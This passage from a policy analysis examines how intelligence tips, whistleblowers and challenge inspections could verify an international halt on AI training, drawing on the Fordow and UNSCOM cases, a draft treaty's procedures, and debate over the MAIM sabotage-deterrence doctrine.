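Governments can be slow to move from suspicion to disclosure, as they were with Iran's second enrichment plant, at Fordow near Qom. Inspectors had been watching the plant at Natanz since its exposure, so Western agencies expected Iran to build another in secret if it wanted material for a bomb. Ghosh reported in Time (*CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*) that in 2006 the CIA saw Iran move an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain where it was building the Fordow plant. The United States said nothing publicly about the plant for three years.

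In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), officials attributed the delay to the site's several possible uses at an early stage. They wanted to wait until it was undeniably an enrichment plant. According to the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, American agencies became highly confident of its purpose only in 2009. The failed claims about Iraq may have made them more careful. The Los Angeles Times (2009) suggested that President Bush may have been reluctant to attack the site partly because those claims would make a new case against Iran harder to believe.

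In the summer of 2009 the American, British and French agencies began preparing a joint briefing for the IAEA. Iran wrote to the IAEA before they could deliver it.

| Date in 2009 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 September | Iran tells the IAEA in a brief letter that it is building a new enrichment plant |
| 23 September | President Obama tells Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, about the site |
| 24 September | The three agencies brief the IAEA in Vienna |
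| 25 September | The American, British and French leaders announce the site, and the IAEA asks Iran for access |
| 4 October | Iran agrees to an inspection |
| 26–27 October | Inspectors visit the plant |

American officials believed Iran had written because it had learned its secret was out, but they would not say how Iran had found out. The question-and-answer document, however, gives the intelligence agencies' answer as "We do not know."

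According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009), the inspectors on the visit saw every part of the plant, took photographs and collected environmental samples. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but Iran had not installed any. Its design matched what several governments had told the IAEA. After the visit, the IAEA could describe the plant from its own inspection, without relying on anyone's secret intelligence.

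The inspectors also had evidence that they could show Iran. Iran had announced in March 2007 that it no longer had to report new plants early, and it said it started building this one in the second half of that year. But commercial satellite images showed construction from 2002 to 2004, and again from 2006. A verifier can show such images to the accused without endangering anyone, so they are worth looking for even when a spy has already supplied the answer.

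Still, Iran had admitted to the Fordow plant before the inspectors arrived. The case is therefore good evidence that secret intelligence can help inspectors check an admission, but weaker evidence that it can get them into a site whose owner denies everything.

The IAEA had more trouble using other secret evidence. Crail's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* reported that since 2005 Western agencies had been giving the IAEA information about suspected Iranian work on a nuclear warhead. Iran called the documents forgeries. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA, said that weapons work had probably taken place if the material was authentic, but that he would underline the "if" three times. In its November report, the IAEA encouraged the governments that had supplied the documents to let it share more of them with Iran, which could hardly respond to evidence it had not seen.

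A secret training run may leave evidence more like those documents than like a plant inside a mountain, and it would be over much sooner. Inspectors reached Fordow 32 days after the joint briefing, long enough to finish the 4.5-day training job about seven times. A country that waited for undeniable proof, as the United States did, would usually still be waiting when its rival finished training the model.

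### American spying through UN inspectors

Inspectors who accept help from spies can end up helping the spies too. In early 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept coded radio messages from Iraqi security forces. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, American officials gave UNSCOM's leaders the information about banned weapons and kept the rest. The remaining information was also valuable, because the same forces protected both the weapons and the government. Newspapers reported that it had helped American officials choose targets for air strikes in December 1998.

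A separate operation was harder to defend. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarised a Washington Post report about a system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. Without UNSCOM's knowledge, the American technicians who installed the system in 1996 had hidden antennas in it to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. These messages had nothing to do with UNSCOM's work. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said everything the United States had done was to support UNSCOM, but refused to comment on whether UNSCOM had known.

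Iraq had already stopped the inspections in August 1998, but these reports damaged the inspectors' reputation just as the Security Council was deciding whether and how to send them back. Arms Control Today wrote that UNSCOM's credibility might have been "fatally undermined". A UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. UNSCOM's leaders also feared the affair would make future arms control agreements harder to verify.

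An inspector in an AI data centre could learn even more that is unrelated to a halt. Daley notes that such access could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. He recommends letting the inspected side check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. The inspected side should also be able to examine the inspectors' equipment, ideally by choosing one of two identical devices for the visit and taking the other apart.

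### From tip to inspection

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections in one procedure. Suppose an engineer reports an undeclared data centre to an American agency. The case could then proceed as follows:

1. The United States passes the information to the Information Consolidation division, the agreement's central office for intelligence. It can also request a challenge inspection itself, as any member state can.
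2. The Executive Council considers the evidence. It can ask for more, propose an inspection or drop the matter.
3. If every member of the council agrees, it calls the inspection.
4. The country where the site is located must open it within 24 hours. In the meantime, other members may watch the site, and their officials may search people and vehicles leaving it.
5. A team that both the requesting and the inspected state have approved enters the site. It reports only what bears on the agreement.

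Step 1 has a serious flaw because everything the division receives also goes to Beijing. An American agency with a source in a Chinese company would be foolish to hand over its evidence. The draft would therefore lose most of the benefit that Carnegie and Carson expect from a body that can keep secrets, at least when the United States and China suspect each other.

The United States could avoid this by naming the site and withholding its reasons. The council might reasonably refuse to act on so little, but satellite pictures of the site could give the United States a reason it can share. It could also request some inspections at random to hide which ones come from tips. If it chose 15 of its 20 sites at random, a Chinese official would know that only a quarter of the visits came from secret information, but not which ones.

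Random visits would quickly use up the quota, however, because the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each member's territory. Suppose a country has 200 buildings that might conceal a data centre, and one of them does. Twenty random inspections would have a 10 percent chance of finding it. If intelligence narrowed the list to 40 buildings, the chance would rise to 50 percent. False tips would also use up inspections, so a rival might plant some early in the year.

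### Can the accused block an inspection?

Under the draft, the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites, because the council's consensus rule makes no exception for a member accused of cheating. Either could also block an inspection of a friendly country, or reject the proposed inspectors one by one unless the two countries had agreed on a list beforehand.

The veto would matter most at undeclared sites, where a tip is likely to be the verifier's only lead, and less at declared data centres, because members must already accept continuous monitoring there. A veto would look suspicious, but an honest government might use one to keep foreigners out of a military base. The agreement would also give it the right to do so, so the other side could not easily treat the veto as a violation.

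Scher and colleagues modelled challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has nearly the opposite rule. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council votes within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The AI council would have only two members, so excluding both would leave nobody to decide. It would be simpler to let each country make a fixed number of inspections without a vote. The New START nuclear treaty gave the United States and Russia up to 18 a year each, though mainly at declared sites. Each side would have to accept some pointless or malicious visits, but the quota would limit their number.

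### What would be left after 24 hours?

The chips at a hidden data centre would probably still be there when inspectors arrived. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers, which weigh roughly 160 tonnes. Moving them all out in a day while foreign officials searched every lorry would be very difficult. Since the draft bans more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, inspectors could prove a violation just by finding the chips, without knowing what they had been used for.

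A halt to training at a declared data centre is much harder to check this way, because the rival may keep the chips to serve customers. The evidence would be mostly software, so officials searching vehicles at the gate would not see the rival hide or destroy it. The rival could stop the training job within minutes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which the rival could copy to another site in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the disks were encrypted, the rival could make everything left on them unreadable almost at once by destroying the key.

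Some traces would be harder to remove:

- the electricity company's records of how much power the site used
- backups and access records on computers elsewhere
- cables and switches that suit training better than serving customers
- the memories of the staff, whom inspectors could interview separately

None of these would prove that the rival had trained a particular model. A missing month of job records would be suspicious, but a real fault or a routine deletion could explain it.

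The rival could also have much more than 24 hours' warning. As a council member, it would hear about the suspicion as soon as the council began to discuss it. The right to search vehicles starts only when the council calls the inspection, so the rival could remove some chips during a long debate.

A better arrangement would secure the evidence before anyone suspected a violation. Each declared site could keep its job records and send the verifier a daily cryptographic hash of them. The rival could still leave a secret job out of the records, but if it rewrote them after learning of a tip, they would no longer match the hash. Losing the records could count as a violation. After a tip, the verifier could compare the records with the site's power use and the engineer's report.

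### When the response is sabotage

If the council blocks an inspection, a state that believes the tip may decide to act alone. The draft lets members take "Protective Actions" against a project to build superintelligence if they have "credible evidence" of it. These can include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes, so vetoing an inspection of a data centre could make an attack on it more likely. Outside emergencies, members should try milder measures such as sanctions first. The council reviews each action afterwards, but if it needs consensus to condemn one, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

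Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the threat of sabotage central to their plan. They argue that any great power would disable a rival's AI project before letting the rival use it to dominate the world, and that knowing this would discourage both sides from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the abilities it would give up and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

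Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that starts with espionage and rises through covert tampering with training, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and physical attacks, to wider hostilities. They acknowledge that someone has to decide at each step whether the rival's project is dangerous or is merely serving customers. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, so that states need not rely on espionage alone. They also suggest that AI systems could one day examine code on site and report only whether the rival was complying, which would protect its other secrets.

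AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will often misjudge their rivals. In one hypothetical example, Washington sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and launches an attack. States could also miss a breakthrough in algorithms that needs few extra chips. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 surprised senior American officials even though they were watching Chinese AI closely. Progress may also be too fast, and spread across too many laboratories, for spies to follow. Spying could itself cause a crisis, because a rival could easily mistake an attempt to check on its progress for an attempt to steal its technology.

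Each side may also fear that the other is about to attack by mistake, and so attack first. A halt could reduce that fear if each side believed the other had halted. Otherwise, a single planted report might start a conflict.

Researchers at RAND called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that threatening its project can be self-defence. They expect international norms to adapt, as they did to nuclear deterrence. This answer is reasonable if the rival is trying to dominate everyone else. It does not justify attacking a rival that has kept its promise to stop, so the case for sabotage still depends on good intelligence.

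The cost of a mistake should determine how much evidence a state needs. Let W be the harm from acting against an honest rival, and D the harm from letting a real violation continue. If action would certainly stop a violation and do no other harm, it is worthwhile on average only when:

odds of cheating > W ÷ D

In the last section's main example, a single report left a 17 percent chance that the halt was real, so the odds of cheating were about 4.7 to 1. A government that attacked every time it was in this position would hit an honest rival about one time in six. On these odds, an attack would make sense only if hitting an honest rival were less than 4.7 times as bad as missing a violation. Hitting an honest rival might be far worse than that if it could start a war between nuclear powers. Attacks can also fail or provoke retaliation even when the rival is guilty, so the odds of cheating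 would need to be higher still. An unnecessary inspection might do only a hundredth as much harm as a missed violation, so odds of cheating as low as 1 to 100 would justify an inspection.

Sabotage that affects only training software would do little immediate damage to a rival that had really stopped training, while an attack on a data centre's power supply would cut off its customers even if training had stopped. But a rival that found that its training software had been tampered with would have good reason to think the other side was preparing to cripple its AI, and might end the halt in response.
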